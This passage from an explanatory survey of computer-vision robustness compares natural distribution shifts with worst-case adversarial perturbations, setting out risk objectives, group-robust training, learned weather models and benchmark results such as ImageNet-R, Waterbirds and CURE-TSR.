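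If the system still gets only the first image right, it now asks for help with that image, which it used to handle alone, and acts wrongly on the second, which it used to refer to a person. If it still gets only the second image right, it used to act correctly on the first and now acts wrongly on it, without asking for help either time. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a record of the system's answer and confidence for each image.

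To see how often this matters, Wei and colleagues took 450 combinations of model and condition and calculated the range of possible values for the share of images that go from an accepted correct answer to an accepted wrong one. In 195 of the combinations, knowing all five counts narrowed the range further than knowing only how many images stayed correct, but often did not give the exact value. Publishing the prediction for every image would give it, with almost no extra work for whoever ran the test. Wei and colleagues used language models to help develop and check their proofs, and they note that nobody has independently replicated the proofs, though the arithmetic of the five states is simple enough to verify by hand.

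Paired evaluation requires the same picture with and without the shift. ImageNet-C and the re-photographed images of ImageNet-ES provide this, but ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the wildlife cameras do not, because their shifted images show different objects. The driving benchmark ACDC comes close because its clear-weather pictures show the same streets, though not the same cars and pedestrians.

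## How do natural shifts differ from worst-case perturbations?

Except for ImageNet-A, the benchmarks above measure a model's average performance on images that nobody selected for a particular model's mistakes. Researchers who study attacks look for the model's worst result instead. Good performance of either kind is called robustness, but a model can have one without the other.

### Three objectives

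An objective is a number that engineers try to lower in training and estimate in testing. As before, f is the model, x an image, y its label, P the training distribution, and ℓ the loss.

For natural shifts, the objective is the expected loss under a new distribution Q:

R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)].

E_Q is the average over images and labels from Q, such as next winter's footage from the same camera.

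Work on attacks uses the adversarial risk:

R_adv(f) = E_P[max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(f(x + δ), y)].

Here δ is a list of changes, one for each pixel value, and Δ is the set of δ the attacker may choose from. Usually Δ contains every δ up to a size limit ε. The size can be the largest change to any one pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, √(Σδᵢ²) (the ℓ2 norm). Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can pick a different δ for every image after studying the model.

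The distributionally robust risk takes the worst case over whole distributions:

R_DR(f) = sup_{Q∈U} E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)].

U is a set of distributions that the system might encounter. It could contain every distribution within a chosen distance of P, or every mixture of a few named groups, such as clear weather and fog. The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no expected loss under these distributions exceeds. For most purposes, it is the largest of those losses.

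Suppose a harbour camera's model misclassifies 2% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If 30% of next winter's images are foggy, the expected loss will be 7.4%. The distributionally robust risk over all mixtures of clear and foggy images is 20%, because the worst mixture is all fog. The adversarial risk is the share of images from P that an attacker can turn into errors with a change in Δ. The two error rates don't determine this share, which could be close to 100%.

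Expected loss under Q and adversarial risk are both special cases of distributionally robust risk. The first is the case where U contains only Q, and the second is the case where U contains every distribution that an attacker can produce by changing each image from P within Δ. The practical differences between them come from what U contains.

| | Expected loss under Q | Adversarial risk | Distributionally robust risk over named groups |
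|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input? | Nobody; it depends on weather, place and equipment | An attacker who knows the model, image by image | An imagined opponent who sets the mix of groups but not the single images |
| Can anyone write down the set of changes? | Usually not; researchers can only collect examples | Yes, for instance at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel value | Yes, once someone has named the groups |
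| How large are the changes? | Often large; dense fog alters most of the image | Usually small, often too small to notice | The images stay the same, but their frequencies can change completely |
| What does a good score guarantee? | Good average performance on Q | For most images from P, no error within Δ | Good average performance on any mix of the groups |

A model can score well on one objective and badly on another. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change by any of the usual norms. Fog is a much larger change, so a model with no errors within Δ might still fail in fog. Conversely, a model could classify every image in a fog test correctly and still have an error within ε of each one.

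The guarantees also differ in how easy they are to check. A random sample of labelled images from Q gives an estimate of the expected loss with a known margin of error. Measuring adversarial risk requires a search for the worst δ, and a search that finds no error may have been too weak, so without a proof, a good adversarial score is an optimistic estimate. Computing the exact answer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that turned out to be weaker than reported.

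Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that distributionally robust training can produce overly pessimistic models when U contains everything within some distance of P, because it prepares them for implausible distributions. Suppose U contains every distribution that makes no image more than ten times as common as it is under P. A model that misclassifies 10% of images under P then has a distributionally robust risk of 100%, because the worst Q consists entirely of those images. No real harbour is likely to produce only the images that one model gets wrong. This U also contains no images that are absent from P, so training against it would not prepare the model for a new kind of fog.

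### Why the worst case is so much worse than chance

A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results, and outputs "pedestrian" if the total is positive. This model is far simpler than a neural network, but it shows what an attacker gains by knowing the weights.

First, change the image at random, by flipping a coin for each value and adding or subtracting ε. Most of the changes cancel out. Each contributes a variance of ε² to the score, and the variances add up, so the standard deviation of the total is

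√(150,528 × ε²) ≈ 388ε.

An attacker who knows the weights subtracts ε wherever the weight is +1 and adds ε wherever it is −1. Each change lowers the score by ε, so the score falls by 150,528ε. This is 388 times the standard deviation of the score change under random perturbation, even though no pixel value changes by more than before.

Suppose an image has a score of 10,000, with pixel values measured in brightness levels from 0 to 255. Changing every value at random by one level typically moves the score by about 388, which is too little to make the system miss the pedestrian. An attacker can make the system miss the pedestrian by changing slightly more than 10,000 of the values, about 7% of them, by one level each, and nobody looking at the picture would notice.

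For weights wᵢ of unequal size, the random shift has a standard deviation of ε√(Σwᵢ²) and the attacker's shift is εΣ|wᵢ|. If the model uses only one pixel, the two are equal. The attacker's advantage comes from combining many small effects, which is why it is so large for images.

Natural changes differ from both independent noise and attacks. If the light gets brighter and every value rises by ε, the score changes by ε times the difference between the numbers of positive and negative weights. That change is zero if the numbers are equal, but if all the weights are positive, the score rises by the full 150,528ε. Dimming the light by the same amount would then lower the score by 150,528ε, which is as damaging as the attacker's best choice. Fog, glare and shadow also change neighbouring pixels together, so a model's performance under random noise is a poor guide to its performance in those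 conditions.

### How errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used similar geometry to connect random noise to attacks. Take an image that a model classifies correctly, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel. Suppose the model misclassifies exactly the images on the far side of a flat boundary (a half-space), and this boundary is a distance d from the original image.

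Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and so

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is about 2.3σ from the original image. The noise typically has a length of σ√150,528, or about 388σ. So if a model is right on 99% of noisy copies, its nearest error is about 167 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

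Reducing a model's error rate in noise moves the nearest error away from the input only slowly. Going from 1 error in 100 to 1 in a million roughly doubles the distance, to 4.8σ. A distance of 10σ would require an error rate of about 1 in 10²³, which no test could confirm by counting mistakes.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's predictions. In one example, the network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle when the noise had a typical length of 31. The formula then predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But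 a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, much closer than the flat-boundary approximation predicts.

For images that already contain noise, a similar result holds without any assumption about the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if any classifier, including a person, gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the noisy copies are within 2.3σ of an error. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples don't require any strange property of neural networks, and that mistakes in noise and mistakes under attack are two forms of the same problem. The theorem supports this for Gaussian noise but doesn't cover fog or a new city, so whether training against perturbations helps there has to be tested by experiment.

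### Which attackers need small perturbations?

The existence of a tiny damaging change does not mean that anyone would use it. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed papers on defences and found that most assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They then looked for real attackers and sorted them by what each attacker has to preserve.

| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
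|---|---|
| An exact resemblance to the original | No convincing example |
| The content | Someone illegally streams a boxing match and crops or re-films it to evade a copyright filter |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A banned visitor disguises their face to get past a camera while guards watch |
| A message or function | A spammer puts an advertisement into an image to evade a spam filter |
| Nothing | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

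The usual example in the literature was a stop sign with subtle changes that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either attack takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A classifier that resists subtle changes but misreads ordinary signs more often could easily make the car less safe.

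They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this, since none had a test error of zero, and many had raised the error on ordinary images to gain resistance to perturbations.

Even a defence that works within its stated limit may offer little protection outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence available for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it within the usual limit on pixel changes. When they changed only the background, by any amount, the defence failed completely, although a person could still read the digits. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, half the time within six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

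### The case for the worst case

Supporters of the worst-case view first cite security. Attackers adapt to defences, so good average performance on last year's attacks may mean little. Ian Goodfellow co-authored the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, but in it he disagrees with the emphasis on ordinary test error. He thinks it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. His example is an attack that takes a single step in the direction that most increases the loss. The resulting images fill no volume in the space of possible images, so random noise would never produce one, yet an attacker can make them at will and most undefended models fail on them.

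Goodfellow suggests weighting ordinary and attacked inputs by how often each is likely to occur, rather than always preparing for the worst. Suppose a defence adds 5 percentage points to the error on ordinary images and removes 65 points from the error on attacked ones. It lowers the average error if the share of attacked images, p, satisfies 65p > 5(1 − p), or p > 7.1%. Gilmer and colleagues give the same threshold for a real defence, adversarial logit pairing, against one particular attack. A stronger attack would raise the threshold if it made the defence less effective. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true in security.

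Another reason to study small perturbations is that they allow exact definitions and proofs. If ε is small enough, every image within ε of a photograph of a stop sign also shows a stop sign, so nobody has to label the altered images. For the linear model above, no attacker can change the answer if the score exceeds εΣ|wᵢ|. An image with a score of 10,000 is therefore provably safe against any change of less than 0.066 brightness levels per value. This guarantee is very weak, but it covers every δ within the limit. No similar proof exists for real fog, because nobody can exactly define the set of all foggy images.

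Randomised smoothing makes proofs possible for neural networks too. The system classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If 99% of all possible noisy copies get the same label, that label is guaranteed to remain the most common one for any image within 2.3σ of the original. This is the distance in Ford and colleagues' formula, used here as a safe radius. Engineers estimate the 99% from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

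Goodfellow and his co-authors on an earlier paper intended small perturbations as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that the solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions optimised the toy measure directly and did not seem to work under other threat models.

The worst case can also matter when there is no attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Suppose a company trains a robot arm to stack crates and uses a vision model to judge from a camera image whether each attempt succeeded. The training reinforces any movement that gets a high score, including one that leaves a crate leaning so that it looks stacked only from the camera's position. Such images might be too rare to appear in a random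 test, but thousands of rounds of optimisation could make them common.

These arguments are good reasons to take a maximum, but weaker reasons to take it over tiny pixel changes. The robot arm can move a crate by half a metre, and a thief can wear a mask, and both change the image much more than that. The argument from proofs does favour small changes, but mainly because they are convenient to analyse. For a camera in fog with nobody trying to fool it, the expected loss under Q is the natural objective if someone can collect images from Q. Otherwise, it may help to take the maximum over more realistic changes.

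### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust training lowers the loss of whichever named group currently has the highest loss. It requires every training image to have a group label, such as "fog", but the finished model does not need one. Any mixture of the groups has an expected loss equal to a weighted average of the group losses, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. The distributionally robust risk is therefore simply

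R_DR(f) = max_g E_{P_g}[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where P_g is the distribution of images in group g.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a data set they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water, so the background is a spurious feature, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. There the model has to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men.

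| Training method | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, full length | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Standard, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Worst-group, full length | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With full-length training, the worst-group objective made no difference on CelebA. A large network can memorise every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves no worst group to improve. Stopping early or strongly penalising large weights prevents this. In the fairest comparison, between the best versions of each method, the objective raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 86.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 88.3% on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

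If a model's true error rate is at most 14% in every group, it is at most 14% on every mixture of them. This guarantee is useful for a harbour where the amount of fog varies from year to year. It does not cover fog denser than the fog in the training group, or a group that nobody named. It also depends on measuring the error on new images, because small groups are easy to memorise. For one Waterbirds model, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, but in the largest group it was only 1.0 point lower.

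Training against small perturbations can make a model rely either more or less on a spurious feature, so it does not reliably prepare the model for natural shifts. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied this mathematically using simulated data with one reliable and one spurious feature. Earlier work had found that adversarial training tends to harm underrepresented groups, but they found that ℓ∞ perturbations could help these groups when the spurious feature was only moderately linked to the label. The perturbations could help even when that link was very strong, if the reliable feature was easier to learn.

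Roughly, the attacker weakens both features by the same amount, so the weaker one loses a larger share of its strength. If the strengths are 3 and 2 and the attacker takes 1 from each, the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to 2. That is good if the stronger feature is the bird and bad if it is the water. The analysis covers linear classifiers and normally distributed features, so it shows that both outcomes are possible but not how common each is with photographs.

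### Training against learned weather

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, keep the adversarial objective but replace the small pixel changes with a model of natural variation, G(x, δ). This is a function that takes an image and a short list of numbers δ, and returns the same scene under different conditions. Training then lowers

E_P[max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(f(G(x, δ)), y)].

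If G(x, δ) = x + δ, the risk is ordinary adversarial risk. For rotation, G is a known formula and δ is an angle. Snow has no such formula, so Robey and colleagues train a second network to act as G, using two sets of unlabelled photographs, one taken in clear weather and one in snow. The two sets need not show the same scenes. The network learns to separate a picture's content from its conditions, so changing δ can add anything from a dusting of snow to a blizzard to a clear picture.

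In these experiments, a learned G needed only two to eight numbers in δ, compared with 150,528 for an attacker who can change every pixel value. The imagined opponent can choose how the snow looks but not the individual pixels. Robey and colleagues found that drawing several values of δ at random usually gave better results than searching for the worst δ step by step, although step-by-step search works better for small pixel perturbations. One possible reason, based on the linear calculation, is that with eight numbers the worst change is only √8, or about 2.8, times as large as a typical random one, so a few random draws come reasonably close to it.

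The most relevant experiment used CURE-TSR, a set of traffic sign images with six levels of snow, rain, haze or loss of colour, from 0 (none) to 5 (severe). G was built from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, and the classifier was trained on labelled images at level 0 and tested at higher levels. The two comparison methods also had labels for the level 2 images, which should have helped them. The table gives accuracy at level 5.

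| Condition | Standard training | Training against pixel perturbations | Training against learned variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

At level 3, which is only slightly worse than level 2, the gains were often small. In snow, for example, accuracy rose from 86.5% with standard training to 88.0%.

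Robey and colleagues also reused and combined their models of variation. A model of darkening built from one set of traffic signs raised accuracy on another set from 47.6% to 73.0%. Applying two models in sequence helped when two conditions occurred together, even though the training data contained them only separately. But accuracy on ImageNet pictures with both altered contrast and simulated fog rose only from 8.4% to 23.2%.

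CURE-TSR shows the same picture of a sign at every level of snow, so the snow must be simulated, and G may have partly learned how one program draws snow. The result is good evidence that training on mild versions of a simulated condition can prepare a classifier for severe versions of it, but weaker evidence about performance in a real blizzard, where snow also sticks to the sign and the lens.

The quality of G also matters. In a test on house numbers, Robey and colleagues saved copies of G at different stages of its training. The earliest copy produced only noise and barely helped the classifier, while later copies helped more. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model like G is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions accurately. Even if training found the worst δ for every image, a low loss would only show that the classifier can handle the variations that G can produce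 from the training images.

Later methods relax the worst-case requirement or try to prove more about a model's robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes work on probabilistic robustness, which requires a model to be right for most perturbations rather than all. The corresponding method for shifts between places or conditions is quantile risk minimisation. With a quantile of 90%, it lowers the loss level that nine out of ten conditions stay below. This avoids sacrificing performance everywhere for one rare condition, but it doesn't account for how badly the model does in the remaining tenth, which for a rescue drone could be the fires with the thickest smoke.

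Robey also covers attempts to certify networks against real-world shifts, with experiments on small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. A certificate that relies on a learned model of fog holds only for fog that the model can generate. An engineer would still need photographs from the harbour to check whether the real fog resembles the generated fog.

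## Does robustness to artificial perturbations carry over to natural shifts?

Photographing a harbour in fog can take a whole winter, while code can add fog to a million existing images overnight. Testing on artificial changes could therefore save engineers a lot of work if the models that handle them best also handle natural changes best. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found little evidence of this. Their results included some exceptions, and other researchers soon found more.

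### The correlations of 2020

Taori and colleagues looked at models that had a robustness intervention or far more training data than usual. They measured each model's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy under a shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. They then compared effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, with effective robustness to adversarial attacks and to image corruptions such as noise and simulated snow.

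Across these models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated with robustness to corruptions at r = 0.24 and with robustness to attacks at r = −0.05. Robustness to corruptions accounted for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness (r²), and robustness to attacks for almost none. Results on the other natural shifts were similar.

These correlations are low partly because there was little robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict. Hardly any accurate model was more than 2 points above the line, and with 10,000 test images the standard error of each accuracy is almost half a point. The result is good evidence that the robustness methods of the time brought no large gain on ImageNetV2, but weaker evidence that robustness to artificial perturbations is unrelated to robustness to natural shifts.

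Averaging over many corruptions can also hide a useful one. Taori and colleagues examined the artificial tests separately and found that none predicted performance under every natural shift, but robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted performance on new data sets better than most. Even so, models trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on those data sets. A corruption can therefore help to identify robust models even if training on it doesn't make models much more robust.

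### Neighbouring video frames

Adversarial training had its clearest success on video. A network may recognise a dog in one frame and miss it in the next, although a person can hardly tell the two frames apart. The pm-k score, the worst-frame test described earlier, measures this by counting a model as correct only if it classifies both an anchor frame and the k frames on either side of it correctly. Taori and colleagues used k = 10.

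The pm-k score is strict. A model that is right on 98% of single frames would be right on all 21 frames in only 65% of clips if its errors were independent, but in 98% of clips if its errors all fell in the same few clips. A low pm-k score with high anchor accuracy therefore means that the model's answers change between frames of the same clip.

The average 6.7-point gain in effective robustness mentioned earlier was on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. On YTBB-Robust, adversarially trained models gained an average of 4.9 points. These gains make sense because neighbouring video frames differ by small changes to many pixels, much as an attacked image differs from the original. But for the ResNet-50 networks, relative robustness (how much the intervention changes accuracy under shift) averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

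One large network, trained partly on its own predictions for 300 million extra images, combined high accuracy with steadier answers. Its effective robustness was +2.4 and +7.4 points on the two sets.

### Drawings, blur and French shopfronts

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ImageNet-R, disputed the conclusion that robustness to artificial perturbations does not carry over to natural shifts. Models were trained on images altered in several ways, then tested on the drawings, toys and other renditions in ImageNet-R. AugMix combines simple operations, such as shifting an image and reducing its number of colours. Style transfer repaints photographs in the style of artworks. DeepAugment, the paper's own method, randomly damages the weights and internal signals of a network built to compress or enlarge images, then passes each photograph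 through it. The output shows the same object with strange distortions.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| About ten times more labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
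| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |

DeepAugment and AugMix together cut error on the renditions by more than 10 points and left error on ordinary photographs almost unchanged. Neither method uses drawings, so artificial changes to the training images helped with a natural shift. Taori and colleagues confirmed this with their own measure, effective robustness, which was +11.2 points for the combination.

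Adversarial training can reduce error on renditions, but it doesn't do so reliably. In the table, it narrows the gap between error on renditions and error on ordinary photographs from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because error on ordinary photographs tripled. Error on renditions also rose. Taori and colleagues tested another adversarially trained network, which had extra layers to remove noise from its internal signals. On ImageNet-R, it had an effective robustness of +22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7 points.

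Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether robustness to simulated blur predicts robustness to real blur. They collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for the names of 100 ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". Every type of intervention that helped on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of simulated corruptions, also helped on these photographs. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave the lowest error on both.

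Data augmentation helped much less on other natural shifts. For StreetView StoreFronts, networks learned to classify shopfronts into 20 types of business using pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019. A ResNet-50's error stayed between 27% and 29% on pictures from an older camera or from 2017 and 2018, but rose to 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix reduced the error in France to 55.4%, while DeepAugment and style transfer raised it to about 59%.

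DeepFashion Remixed tests how well networks recognize clothes when their size, the viewpoint, the zoom or the amount of occlusion changes. The standard network's mean average precision fell from 77.6 to 55.1 out of 100 under these changes, and no method raised the lower score by much more than 3 points. Training on images with rectangles erased, which imitates occlusion, raised the score on heavily occluded clothes only from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer, which doesn't hide any part of the image, raised it to 43.2.

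Hendrycks and colleagues called the gains on renditions and real blur "a resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks. That is too strong, because the only direct test of a corruption against its natural counterpart was for blur, with 1,000 photographs. Still, the two teams' measurements conflict much less than their conclusions. Drawings and blurred pictures have unusual textures, but ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so a method that makes networks less dependent on texture has little to correct there. French shopfronts differ in architecture, which none of the artificial changes imitates. On this reading, robustness carries over when the artificial change disturbs the same cues as the natural one. Even then the gain may be small, as the results for erased rectangles show.

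### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

If it matters how closely artificial corruptions match natural changes, a better selection of corruptions should better predict robustness to natural shifts. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for rules for making that selection. They measured the overlap between each pair of 40 corruptions, meaning how much training on one protects a network against the other. Grouping corruptions with similar patterns of overlap gave six categories. Five had an obvious theme (spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour distortions), and the sixth was a mixture.

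Laugros and colleagues then assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random and tested 21 models on them. For each benchmark, they calculated how closely the models' drops in accuracy matched their drops on five natural test sets. With six corruptions per benchmark, the average correlation was 0.67 if the corruptions came from two categories, 0.69 if they came from three and 0.72 if they came from all six. Using three corruptions from each of the six categories raised it to 0.75, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C. Benchmarks that drew unevenly on the categories did worse. The improvement over ImageNet-C was largest for renditions, where the correlation was 0.71 compared with 0.57. On ImageNetV2, however, ImageNet-C was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.79, and they could not explain why.

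The correlation of 0.86 on ImageNetV2 and the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found measure different things, so they don't conflict. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which tends to shrink as models become more accurate. Suppose a natural shift multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by 0.61 and a corruption multiplies them by 0.37. A model with 70% ordinary accuracy then loses 11 points to the natural shift and 24 to the corruption, while a model with 85% loses 7 and 17. The more accurate model has the smaller drop on both tests, so the drops are correlated even though neither model has any effective robustness.

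Laugros and colleagues noted that accuracy drops are comparable only between models with similar ordinary accuracy, and said that theirs met this condition. But their models ranged from the small ResNet-18 to a very large network with extra pretraining, so general accuracy probably explains part of the high correlations. Their comparison between benchmarks is more informative than the correlations themselves, because every benchmark used the same 21 models. More varied and balanced benchmarks had higher correlations, although the average gain over ImageNet-C was only about 0.05.

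Natural conditions also combine effects that corruption benchmarks usually apply one at a time. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a camera in dim light. A longer exposure blurs anything that moves, a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, and a higher sensor sensitivity adds noise. Correcting one problem tends to worsen another, so a photograph taken at dusk may have all three. A model that is robust to each effect alone could still fail on the combination.

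They propose instead to diagram which factors influence which (light affects exposure time, for example, which affects blur) and to use the diagram to estimate how much accuracy would change if one factor changed. If the diagram is correct and the relevant camera settings are recorded, the estimate can come from ordinary photographs, without restaging the scene. An engineer could use it to decide which setting to adjust, which isn't possible with an average over simulated corruptions.

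### When adversarial training makes a model rely on the background

Adversarial training can also make a natural shift more harmful. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why with a linear model that predicts a number y from features x using weights θ. The attacker may change the features by any δ whose size, measured by the ℓp norm, is at most ε. The worst squared error is then

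(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖_q)², where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The attacker therefore adds ε‖θ‖_q to the size of the error, and training against the attack favours weights that keep this term small. Suppose the model has to output +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. It has one feature for the bird's shape and one for the background, and both equal the correct output in nearly all the training images. The model could put a weight of 1 on the shape, or 0.5 on each feature.

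| What the attack limits | Attacker's effect, shape only | Attacker's effect, shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | ε | 0.5ε |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | ε | 0.71ε |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | ε | ε |

Using the background halves the attacker's effect under an ℓ1 limit and reduces it by nearly a third under an ℓ2 limit, because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between two features. A model trained against such attacks will therefore use the background even if it is a slightly less reliable cue. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change both features fully, so the background offers no protection unless it is the larger signal. If the background feature were ±2 instead of ±1, it would have the same influence on the output with a weight of only 0.25, and the attacker's effect would fall to 0.75ε.

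Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained against ℓ2 attacks and half against ℓ∞ attacks, at five strengths each. One test used ImageNet-9, a dataset of objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto other backgrounds. The score is the accuracy a model loses when the background comes from a random class instead of the object's own. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models lost more than the standard networks. So did five of the ten ℓ∞ models, about as expected if ℓ∞ training made no difference. A ResNet-50 trained against strong ℓ2 attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard one.

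On Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land or water, the accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the wrong one was wider for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models than for the standard networks. In both tests, the gaps generally grew with the strength of the attacks used in training. This pattern fits the theory well, including the weaker effect of ℓ∞ training.

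They also argued that adversarial training hurts only when a shift breaks the link between object and background. As evidence, they reported that the ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ordinary accuracy was about the same for all the models, but the ratio for ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual rooms and positions, was lower for the adversarially trained ones. This is less convincing than the background tests, because adversarially trained models are less accurate in general, and a less accurate model usually keeps a smaller share of its accuracy under a natural shift. In the earlier example with odds multiplied by 0.37, a model with 85% ordinary accuracy keeps 80% of that accuracy, and a model with 70% keeps 66% of its accuracy. The lower ObjectNet ratio could therefore be partly due to low accuracy rather than the backgrounds.

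A spurious feature can protect a model against adversarial attacks. Moayeri and colleagues gave most training images in five CIFAR-10 classes a slight red tint and most of those in the other five a green one. The more closely the tint followed the class, the better the networks did under attack on test images with the same tints. This result contrasts with earlier work, which often blamed spurious features for vulnerability to attacks. The tint would not help on images from a camera that does not add it.

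Wang and colleagues (2026) narrow the conditions for the trade-off. The exceptions described earlier, in which perturbations help underrepresented groups, apply only to ℓ∞ perturbations, since ℓ2 perturbations brought no consistent gain. Both kinds could reduce accuracy on balanced test data when the spurious feature was closely linked to the label and easier to learn than the reliable one. To make the mathematics tractable, they trained one classifier, used it to perturb the data once, and trained a second classifier on the result. Ordinary adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step, gave matching results on the same simulated data.

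These conditions are hard to apply in practice because nobody has a good way to measure how easily a network learns "pedestrian" compared with "pavement". An engineer who needs protection against attacks can instead test for the side effect directly, by pasting objects onto unusual backgrounds and comparing the network's accuracy on these images before and after adversarial training.

### Predicting which photographs will fail

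The 2020 correlations concern which models are robust. An engineer with one fixed model instead needs to find the images it will fail on without physically testing them all. Wei and colleagues addressed this problem in an experiment on the re-photographed pictures of ImageNet-ES and its printed successor. These pictures are a useful case between artificial and natural shifts, because a real camera and real light produce the change but the scene is an existing image.

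As described earlier, they used each classifier's response to digital corruptions to identify the riskiest 20% of the original images it had classified correctly. They averaged this response over 18 corrupted copies of each image, made with nine corruptions at two severities each. They also tried a ranking based on 18 changes in geometry and brightness, which requires the same number of model runs.

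| How the images were ranked | Failures found, mild screen photographs | Failures found, mild print photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Response to 18 digital corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Response to 18 changes of geometry and brightness | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the original image | 58% | 36% |
| At random (expected) | 20% | 20% |

Suppose a model classifies 400 original pictures correctly but fails on 60 of them after someone prints and re-photographs them. Testing 80 pictures chosen by the corruption ranking would find about 27 of the failures, compared with about 22 for the confidence ranking and 12 for a random choice. The corruption ranking's advantage over confidence is modest, but all 44 classifiers showed it on both kinds of photograph. It requires 18 extra runs of the model per image, which is usually much less work than taking more photographs.

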